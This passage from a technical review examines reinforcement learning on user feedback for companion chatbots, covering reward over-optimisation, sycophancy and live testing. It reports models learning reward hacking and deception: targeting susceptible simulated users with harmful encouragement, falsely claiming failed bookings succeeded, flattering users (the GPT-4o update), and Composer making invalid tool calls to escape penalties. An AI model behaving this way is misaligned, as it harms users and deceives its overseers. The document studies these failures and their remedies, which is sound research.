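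Nie and colleagues compared GRPO with online DPO in a live A/B test, training both from the same starting model on the same data. GRPO increased engagement breadth by 1.52% over online DPO. They suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the replies, but they didn't test this explanation. They also think several other design choices may matter more than the choice of loss.

### Which conversations to train on

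One of those choices is the age of the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on conversations from their latest deployed version and on conversations from earlier versions. In an A/B test, training on the newer prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% over the older ones. Switching to GRPO raised breadth by about the same amount, but a developer with a steady supply of logs can get the gain from newer prompts without changing the algorithm.

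The likely reason is that a logged conversation contains the old model's replies as well as the user's messages. If Orla used to answer bad news with brisk tips, many old logs contain users reacting to tips. A newer Orla who offers sympathy will seldom face those conversations, so training on them helps her little. But recent logs also reflect users' current interests and the characters popular at the time, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the change in the model.

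The developer must also choose among the recent conversations. Nie and colleagues favour those in which the scores of several candidate replies vary most, since a low average score often reflected a long conversation instead of a difficult one. Variance is also a better guide because GRPO learns by comparing replies to the same message. Suppose one message yields replies that score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another yields −3.0, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1. The second has a much lower average, but its replies are nearly equal, so there is almost nothing to learn from comparing them. Choosing by variance leaves out such groups, in which GRPO's normalisation would magnify small differences that may be noise.

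Scores may vary because some replies are better or because the reward model is erratic on unfamiliar conversations, so high variance doesn't prove that a prompt is useful. Scoring the same replies with a second reward model would help distinguish these cases. Nie and colleagues don't report an A/B test of variance-based selection, so its effect on users is less certain than that of fresh prompts.

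### One reply with the history fixed

In all of this training, each episode starts with an unchanged conversation from the log and ends when the model finishes its reply. Nie and colleagues chose this approach because it avoids simulating the user.

Ending each training episode after one reply makes it hard for the policy to learn to hold back advice until it is useful. Suppose the best way to help Mara is to ask what went wrong, listen to the answer, and offer one relevant tip two messages later. The episode ends after the question, so the policy gets credit for asking only if the reward model predicts that the question will lead to a helpful exchange. A reward model that scores finished advice higher will steer the policy towards giving tips immediately. Labels based on later events, such as whether the user continued, can make the score partly reflect what happens after the reply. But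 these labels describe what followed replies by older models, and the new policy may handle Mara's answer differently.

Because the history is fixed, the policy also never has to continue a conversation from its own replies during training. A habit such as ending every reply with a question may look harmless in a single reply but become tiresome after twenty. Fresh prompts reduce this problem because they contain the latest version's habits, but only after users have encountered those habits. Training over whole conversations would address the problem sooner, but would require a person or a model to write Mara's side.

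### PPO compared with DPO and best-of-N

DPO is cheaper than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate replies during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much to train. It also cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. Both figures come from general assistant training with older models. They are a reason for a developer with noisy user logs to spend on better data before spending on a different algorithm.

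The survey recommends PPO when the preference data are limited or biased, and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, as the default otherwise. User logs are certainly biased, but PPO doesn't correct this bias. It can explore replies that aren't in the log, but a reward model trained on that same log scores them. If users chose flattering replies, PPO may only find replies that flatter them more effectively.

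Results in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) favoured DPO over PPO. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,600 Japanese conversations that people had rated from 0 to 10 for 12 qualities, including empathy, consistency and trustworthiness. They then used PPO or DPO to tune two seven-billion-parameter chat models for each quality separately. For DPO, the chat model first wrote two replies to each conversation and the reward model picked the better one.

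DPO raised the predicted ratings by about 0.6 points on average for one model and 0.4 for the other. PPO changed them by less than 0.05. When a person ranked the replies for the intended quality, DPO had the better average rank in 17 of the 24 comparisons, PPO had it in six, and they tied in one.

Yoshida and colleagues' comparison is poor evidence that DPO is the stronger method for dialogue, because they ran PPO for two passes over the data and DPO for 120. One PPO run also went badly wrong, with the perplexity of its replies (a measure of how improbable they were under the original model) rising from 22 to 914. Only one person rated each quality, and for one of the models this person ranked PPO's replies above the untuned model's on all 12 qualities, although the predicted ratings had hardly changed. The study does show that DPO can work in dialogue with little tuning where a short PPO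 run fails.

In the best-controlled recent comparison, Liu and colleagues found a large advantage for fresh replies under both DPO and GRPO. They also note earlier results in which online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. Together with Meta's small gain from GRPO over online DPO, these results suggest that most of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from training on the policy's own current replies, and less from the clipped objective.

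In a companion app, a separate reward model can also learn from Mara's thumbs-up and then score any number of new replies. DPO can't use the thumbs-up directly because it needs pairs. The reward model may also be more accurate. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on the same pairs, and at all three model sizes the DPO models were worse at picking the summary that people preferred. This may be because a reward model can represent a strong preference by changing one number, while a DPO model has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With β = 0.05, a one-point difference in reward requires a change of 20 in the relative log-probability of the two replies.

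Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without changing the policy. It has the strongest live result with user signals, a retention gain of over 30% reported by Chai Research. It is also easier to control, since picking the best of four replies can shift the distribution by at most 0.64 nats. By contrast, two of Huang and colleagues' PPO runs with their smallest model ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model, and GPT-3.5 chose the summaries from those runs over human ones less than 20% of the time.

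Best-of-N takes more computation the more an app is used. An app that sends 70 million replies a day and picks each from four drafts has to generate 210 million extra drafts daily. Huang and colleagues' whole PPO run used one million replies, and the app would generate that many extra drafts in about seven minutes. PPO does much more computation per reply because it also updates the weights, but it runs once per model version instead of once per message. Developers can first use best-of-four to find out whether users like the replies that the reward model scores highly, before turning to PPO.

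## What a model learns to exploit in user signals

PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-four sampling can, and in doing so it may find replies that score highly without being good. Developers call it over-optimisation when training keeps raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving.

A reward model trained on thumbs ratings, hearts and retries can give PPO the wrong reward in two ways. It may mispredict users' feedback, or it may correctly predict that users will give positive feedback to responses that are bad for them, such as flattery. More data reduces the prediction errors, but a reward model with perfect predictions would still reward flattery.

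### Why further training finds more errors

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and the two vary equally from reply to reply. A reply that scores three points above average is then only 1.5 points better on average, and the rest is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are both normally distributed, this error makes quality rise less than the score but can't make replies worse, because a higher score still goes with higher expected quality. They attribute actual declines in quality mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if users usually chose the warmer of two replies, the reward model may give its highest score to a reply made up entirely of endearments, even though no user ever rated one like it.

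Measuring the decline requires a verdict on true quality at every stage of training, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, used PPO to raise the smaller models' scores, and tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in quality followed

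$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = e<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The table uses invented values, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3.

| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.71 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.22 (peak) |
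| 144 | 12.0 | 1.85 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

In this example, the policy has made three quarters of its possible gain after 9 nats. Stopping well before the peak therefore gives up little of the gain, while going past the peak can erase all of it.

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for reply length did not remove the decline in quality. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, over-optimisation in such training can begin before the policy has gone through the data once.

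Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain from a simplified model:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *s* is the standard deviation of reply quality, and *p* is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given message. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy adds risk without raising the ceiling. The logarithm grows slowly, so even with *p* = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million raises the ceiling by only 8%.

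The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best quality they could reach rose roughly with the square root of log *M*, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. However, they reweighted or selected replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a developer can't use the formula to set a safe PPO budget.

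Both studies use the large reward model's output as the ground truth. Neither measures what happens when users themselves click on the wrong reply.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences increases it. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with the user scores *g* points more than every reply that doesn't. If the policy starts by agreeing with probability *p*, the policy that maximises the reward with a KL penalty of weight β agrees with probability *p*′, where

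$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{g/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose Mara writes that the examiner failed her out of spite, which isn't true, and Orla would agree 10% of the time. With *g* = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and Orla agrees 45% of the time. Halving β raises that to 86%. Real runs usually stop before reaching this optimum, but they still make agreement more likely.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the chosen replies more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so optimising a preference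 reward doesn't always increase sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with the many tests that count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. That rate depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, and post-training changes the firmness far more.

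Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. If they are right, this is a serious problem for user signals, since Mara always rates replies to her own messages, while a contractor reading the same conversation has no stake in the examiner's guilt.

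### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing reward signals for reinforcement learning.

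Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

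OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to the ratings. The update also included memory changes and fresher data, and the company's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasised short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither explanation includes a comparison that removes only the thumbs reward, so its contribution is unknown.

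Adding a new reward signal can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Under GRPO's normalisation, a reward used alone has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding a second, uncorrelated reward that varies just as much lowers that correlation to 0.71. OpenAI has not said that its training worked this way, but most methods that sum rewards have some version of this effect.

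Predicting users' ratings better would probably not have prevented the episode. The users in the A/B test liked the model, so a more accurate reward model might have pushed it further in the same direction.

### Four faults in Meta's user-signal models

Nie and colleagues kept predicted thumbs-ups out of the reinforcement learning reward for Meta's chat characters partly because of four faults in the data. The last column of this table gives the likely effect of using predicted thumbs-ups as a reward.

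| Fault | What users do | What PPO could reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Leave a clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer | Long answers given at once, without asking |
| Reactions at farewells | Give a thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good wishes | Flattery and early goodbyes |
| Rates that differ by use | React more in some kinds of conversation than in others | Replies that sound like the kind with more reactions |
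| Credit for earlier turns | React because the conversation has gone well so far | Little, while the history is fixed |

The first two faults concern the reply itself, so PPO can act on them immediately. Meta's other team saw this when training on heart reactions produced replies that said "bye". If Mara asks how to prepare for her next test, the most useful reply may be to ask what went wrong in the last one, but a model trained to predict thumbs-ups would give a higher score to a page of advice.

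Ratings vary with the kind of chat, and a rating can reflect earlier turns as well as the reply it is attached to. These errors are harder to exploit when training covers one reply at a time, because comparing replies to the same message cancels much of the error. Training over whole conversations would remove this protection, because the policy could then steer Mara towards the kind of chat that gets the most thumbs-up.

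Unwanted habits don't always come from the reward. When the policy began using more emojis even though the reward model couldn't detect them, Nie and colleagues concluded that it was copying earlier turns in the logged conversations. That is plausible, but the reward model may still have given higher scores to the bubbly wording that often accompanies emojis. A developer could check by using the reward model to score pairs of replies that differ only in how bubbly they sound. If the scores barely differ, cleaning the prompts is more promising than retraining the reward model.

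### Version 12

Nie and colleagues saw clear over-optimisation in version 12 of their model. They compared each new version with the previous one using two sets of preference models trained on annotators' choices, one set for conversations from public traffic and the other for conversations from internal testing. The public-traffic models normally preferred the new version's replies 50–65% of the time.

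For version 12, this win rate jumped to 70.7%, but it fell to 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live A/B test, engagement breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They cite this failure as a reason for keeping user-signal models out of the reward, so version 12's reward may have included them. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team later changed its annotation guidelines and data mix to reduce it.

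The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%, though elsewhere their report gives the limit as 70%. Later versions stayed within the 65% limit and engagement rose again. But these limits are based on one clear failure among eight public releases, and the right number for another app could easily be different.

### Annotators misjudge users too

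Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators are a poor substitute for users because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while users have their own goals, circumstances and values. On this view, a developer who relies on annotators is optimising for researchers' idea of a good reply. If a reward model trained on annotators' judgements gives replies a lower helpfulness score, users may not agree that the replies got worse.

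Gao and colleagues point out that hired annotators may choose replies that only appear to do what was asked. The models that preferred version 12's replies 70.7% of the time were also trained on annotators' choices, but version 12 did not raise engagement.

One clear advantage of using annotators is that the model usually has no information about the one who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Orla, however, rates replies in her own conversation, and twenty messages can reveal a great deal about her.

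### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can do with that information. They used language models to play the users and rate the replies. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama 3 8B on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which needs no separate reward model, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in four settings.

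| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Travel booking | A booking that seemed to work, when the tool had failed out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | A pleasant experience after taking it | To leave out the dangers |
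| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

Llama had started with safety training and behaved well in most of these conversations. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, leaving as few as 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background no longer described those users as gullible.

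The rarity of exploitable users offers little protection, because the best-rated reply in one conversation doesn't depend on how other users would rate theirs. A small group gives training fewer chances to find a trick that works on them, but it also makes the damage hard to see in averages. If the policy moves 20 nats from the reference model in 2% of conversations and not at all in the rest, the average KL divergence rises by only 0.4 nats.

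The researchers tried two mitigations, with mixed results. The first was to add public safety data, up to 75% of the training mix. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already a poor guide to harmful behaviour, because the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model.

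GPT-4o-mini also removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. In therapy chats, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

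Simulations like these can't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the prompts determined what the simulated users liked. Williams and colleagues also call their risky-advice setting unrealistic. Real users rarely rate anything, so a susceptible 2% might supply almost no labels, or a large share of them if people who depend on a companion rate it more often. A real app would also combine ratings with helpfulness and safety rewards, which this experiment left out. Sharma and colleagues found that some potentially distorting conversations with Claude had above-average approval. This makes it credible that some real users would reward such replies, but doesn't show that training would lead to the same targeting.

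### Which remedies fit which faults

A ceiling on the win rate measured by the reward model limits how far a single release can exploit that model's errors, but small steps still add up across releases. If each of eight successive releases beats the one before it 60% of the time, with all of them scored by the same Bradley–Terry model, the last would beat the starting version about 96% of the time. The ceiling also applies equally whether a 60% win rate comes from better replies or from flattery.

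A second reward model helps when its errors differ from the first one's, as version 12 showed. Two models trained on data from people who enjoy agreement will both score it highly. User-signal models may also be a weak check because they may have given no warning of the drop in engagement. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predicted continuation and thumbs-ups trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

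For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint that keeps the trained policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting policy does. They proved that the policy closest to ordinary training that satisfies it comes from a corrected reward:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

*A* is 1 if the reply endorses a false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to prevent an increase. In the spiteful examiner example, λ would be 0.2, and Orla would go back to agreeing 10% of the time. The researchers did not train a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement, and PPO would reinforce replies that endorse the belief too subtly to be detected. A constraint on the average would also do little to protect a susceptible 2% of users, so a developer would need to check the constraint separately for different groups.

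Synthetic counter-pairs suit faults that a developer can name. To counter the effects of delayed feedback, a developer can add pairs in which a well-chosen question is preferred to a premature answer. For farewells, the pairs can favour a reply that continues an unfinished conversation. The pairs need to come from the situations where the fault occurs, because the general safety data that Williams and colleagues added helped little in the situations they studied.

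Editing the reward model directly is less dependable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identified and removed a direction in reward models' internal states that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. On one test, one model then accepted a wrong suggestion in 16% of the cases it had previously judged correctly, down from 36.5%. On another test, a different model's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

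Stopping training early is a good defence against prediction errors, because they matter more as the policy moves away from familiar replies. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty let the policy reach a higher reward-model score at a given distance, but did not improve true quality at that distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

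Early stopping is less effective against bias in the signal itself. Shapira and colleagues proved that if agreeing replies score higher on average, even very weak optimisation increases agreement. If training stops when Orla's odds of agreeing about the examiner have doubled, she agrees 18% of the time instead of 45%, which is still nearly twice as often as before training.

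## Testing with live users and retraining

PPO can raise the reward model's score without improving the replies, so a developer also needs evidence from people who use the new model. Most developers collect it in a repeating cycle. They deploy a model, log conversations for days or weeks, update the reward models, train a new dialogue model and test it offline. They then give the new model to a random share of users, and if it does better than the current one, they deploy it to everyone and start logging again.

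*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "batch online". Each new model produces the next batch of data, but training uses a fixed log.

### Why developers wait

If the weights changed while Mara was chatting, one thumbs-up from her could alter Orla's replies to other people before anyone had tested the change. A/B tests would also be harder to interpret, because the model would change from day to day.

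Working in batches leaves time for offline tests. At Meta, annotators chat with a character and see replies from both the old and new models at each turn. The conversation continues from one of the two replies, chosen at random, so the chat history isn't biased towards either model. Nie and colleagues also run standard benchmarks, which can reveal side effects of training for engagement. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

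An app can adapt during a conversation without changing the language model. *AURA* (2025) describes a survey chatbot that keeps a table of how useful each type of question is likely to be. The chatbot picks a question type at random 30% of the time, updates the table after each answer, and discards the changes when the conversation ends.

*Position* (2026), however, argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, because a system that ignores feedback until people decide to update it performs worse than it could. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) treats the two approaches as compatible, with quick learning during a deployment and slower analysis between deployments.

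### Cycles of hours and days

Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs regression tests and deploys a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

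Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. By contrast, training on hearts made Meta's assistant ask fewer questions.

A five-hour cycle is long enough for Cursor because users usually respond to an edit within an hour. The developers of a companion app would have to wait through 33 such cycles to learn whether Mara was still active a week later. The evidence for short cycles in chat products is thin. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that Grok 4.2 would improve weekly from user feedback, but an announcement provides little information about the training.

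A simulation shows how errors can build up over frequent updates. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models do 30 tasks a day, mostly online shopping, and trained them each night on attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge read simulated users' reactions and misclassified polite thanks as success, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five runs that used this judge stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but then their performance declined.

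In customer-service tasks where the customer couldn't see whether the agent had succeeded, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. These models had under two billion parameters and learned from few examples, so updates to a large app's model should be more stable. But a large model would also be trained to repeat failures if users who couldn't see the outcome thanked it for them.

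### How reward models go stale

A new policy produces replies that differ from those its reward model was trained on. Nie and colleagues measured the effect by testing four successive reward models on four batches of annotators' choices, collected while the annotators chatted with characters. Each reward model was trained on all the data up to its date. The table shows how often each model picked the reply the annotator preferred. Random guessing would score 50%.

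| Reward model's latest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The previous reward model's accuracy on each new batch was between 50.3% and 54.6%, barely better than guessing. Retraining raised accuracy on the December batch from 54.6% to 66.9% without noticeably lowering it on older batches. Developers should therefore add new data to the old instead of replacing it.

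The September model did no worse on data three months newer than on data one month newer. This suggests differences between batches more than gradual ageing, and those differences could come from the new chat model, the annotators or the topics. On batches where annotators judged finished conversations, the reward models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell more between batches, from 72–73% on their own latest batch to 56–62% on the next. Paid annotators provided all of these labels, so the figures don't measure how quickly a model of users' thumbs-ups or retries would lose accuracy.

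### What Meta measured in live tests

Nie and colleagues usually gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, then compared the groups over seven days. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the share of periods, such as days, in which user *i* was active, and *S<sub>i</sub>* that user's total activity. For a group of *n* users,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

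Depth can fall even when no user sends fewer messages. If 40 active users send 30 messages each, depth is 30. If a better model also attracts ten casual users who send five messages each, depth drops to 25, although total activity rises by 4%. Driving casual users away would raise depth but reduce total activity, so a developer needs to check both.

All but one of the eight versions deployed after launch, version 12, increased both measures relative to the model they replaced. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, from version 14, which also increased depth by 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%.

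These gains can't be credited to user signals alone. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which increased breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 could also add pictures without being asked and gained another 2.1%, though it included other improvements. The team also changed its training algorithm, prompts and annotation guidelines. It used predicted continuation and thumbs-ups only to help choose SFT examples. Nie and colleagues caution that model updates don't account for all of the growth in engagement after launch.

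A one-week test may also be too short to show whether a preference lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama that were either warm and relationship-seeking or cool and formal. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. On the study's fitted trend, the gap was still more than nine points after five sessions, when a one-week test would have ended.

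### Rewards that arrive later

A developer who wants users to keep coming back might try to reward that directly, most simply by predicting whether the user will reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this and several other signals in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using 3.1 million replies from Meta's BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a classifier, had the chatbot write 20 replies, and picked the reply the classifier scored highest.

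| What the classifier predicts | Wins minus losses against the original chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no classifier | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

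Paid judges compared the replies, and GPT-3.5 classified them by behaviour. Selecting replies likely to get any response made controversial replies more common, perhaps because provoking people is an easy way to get an answer. Selecting replies likely to get a joyful response halved the controversial ones, although Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. They selected among the chatbot's replies without training it, so PPO might have strengthened these effects.

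Return visits are closer to what an app's owner wants, but one reply has little influence on them. Suppose that asking a user about siblings she has already mentioned lowers her chance of returning from 40% to 39%. Even if the app assigned the mistake at random, a developer would need about 37,000 conversations with it and 37,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. The effect is harder to detect in ordinary logs because forgetful replies occur more often in long conversations, whose users are more likely to return anyway.

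A model can predict retention well by recognising loyal users. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* treats high accuracy in such models as a possible warning sign and describes retention rewards as experimental. Chai Research avoided this problem when it raised retention by 30%, because it took its labels from retries and continued chats and used retention only to judge the result.

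Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning* gives the most detailed account of including users' later behaviour in the reward. Kaon, which works on companion and interactive fiction products, found that models that won offline comparisons of single replies often did no better than average with live users. It added reading time, continued chatting and return visits to the reward. In one live experiment, users sent 22.7% more messages, and the share of new users active on day 7 rose by 14.6% (± 3.9).

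Much of the work went into deciding which replies to penalise when a conversation ends. Kaon does not penalise conversations that end naturally, for example with a goodbye or a finished story. When one ends abruptly, Kaon assigns most of the penalty to recent replies that both changed the conversation's direction and were inconsistent with what came before, such as a sudden change in a character's personality. Reading time counts only if a separate quality score is high enough, because otherwise the model would be rewarded for padding its replies. If time spent rises while return visits fall, Kaon restores the previous model.

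Kaon also builds preference pairs from two points in one conversation, such as a skimmed reply at turn 10 and a carefully read one at turn 20. It argues that this removes the influence of context because the user and character are the same. But the two replies answer different messages, so the later one may have been preferred because Mara had reached a more interesting part of her story. A regeneration gives a cleaner comparison because it answers the same message as the original reply. Kaon reports a 2.3% rise in day-7 retention from its pairs, which suggests they still contain useful information.

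### Training over whole conversations

Reinforcement learning can give a reply credit for what happens later. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward after the *t*-th reply (not the *t*-th token) in a conversation with *T* replies, that reply's return is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, if Mara finally works out what went wrong in her test after Orla's fifth reply, and this earns a reward of 1, the first reply gets 0.66 and the fourth 0.9. A poor third reply gets 0.81 despite having contributed nothing. Over many conversations this averages out, because poor replies lead to good outcomes less often.

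Calculating returns for new replies would normally require someone to play Mara. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training a model, called a Q-function, on logged conversations to predict *G<sub>t</sub>* from the conversation so far and the reply. They use the Q-function as the reward model in ordinary single-reply GRPO. If Orla asks what went wrong and such questions have usually led to good outcomes, the question gets a high score before Mara answers it.

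They prove that if a new policy's replies have at least as high an expected Q-value as the old policy's at every point, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. The proof assumes exact Q-values, but a trained Q-function is least reliable on replies unlike those in the logged conversations. They therefore deploy each new policy in an A/B test, which also supplies the data to train the next Q-function.

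The method, IterPO, was tested in six simulated negotiations between copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations. The table gives the average discounted outcome on new scenarios, where higher scores are better.

| Negotiation | Before training | GRPO on immediate rewards | PPO over conversations | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
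| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Looking ahead helped most in negotiations over several items or issues, and made almost no difference when selling a single item. PPO over whole conversations barely improved on the untrained model. It learned from the same logged batches as the other methods, so this result is weak evidence about how well PPO works when it trains on newly generated conversations.

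The results may not carry over to companion chat. A negotiation ends with a deal whose value can be calculated, and discounting encourages the agent to finish quickly. Mara's conversations have no such score. If the reward were the number of messages still to come, the same method would train Orla to prolong the conversations.

Other researchers reward each turn. In emotional-support dialogue, *MICA* (2026) compares each reply's return with the returns of other replies at the same turn, since early replies have more of the conversation ahead of them. It combines this with a comparison of immediate rewards across all turns. In a simulation in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), choosing the best reply at each turn sometimes made the whole five-turn conversation worse, because replies that were acceptable individually formed a harmful exchange.

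### How a model shapes its next batch of data

Each deployed model affects which users stay to supply the next batch of preference data. Suppose half of new users want comfort and half want advice, and the current Orla retains 60% of the first group and 30% of the second each month. After one month, two thirds of the remaining users want comfort, and after two months 80% do. A reward model trained on their choices will favour comforting replies, and the next Orla may lose users who want advice even faster.

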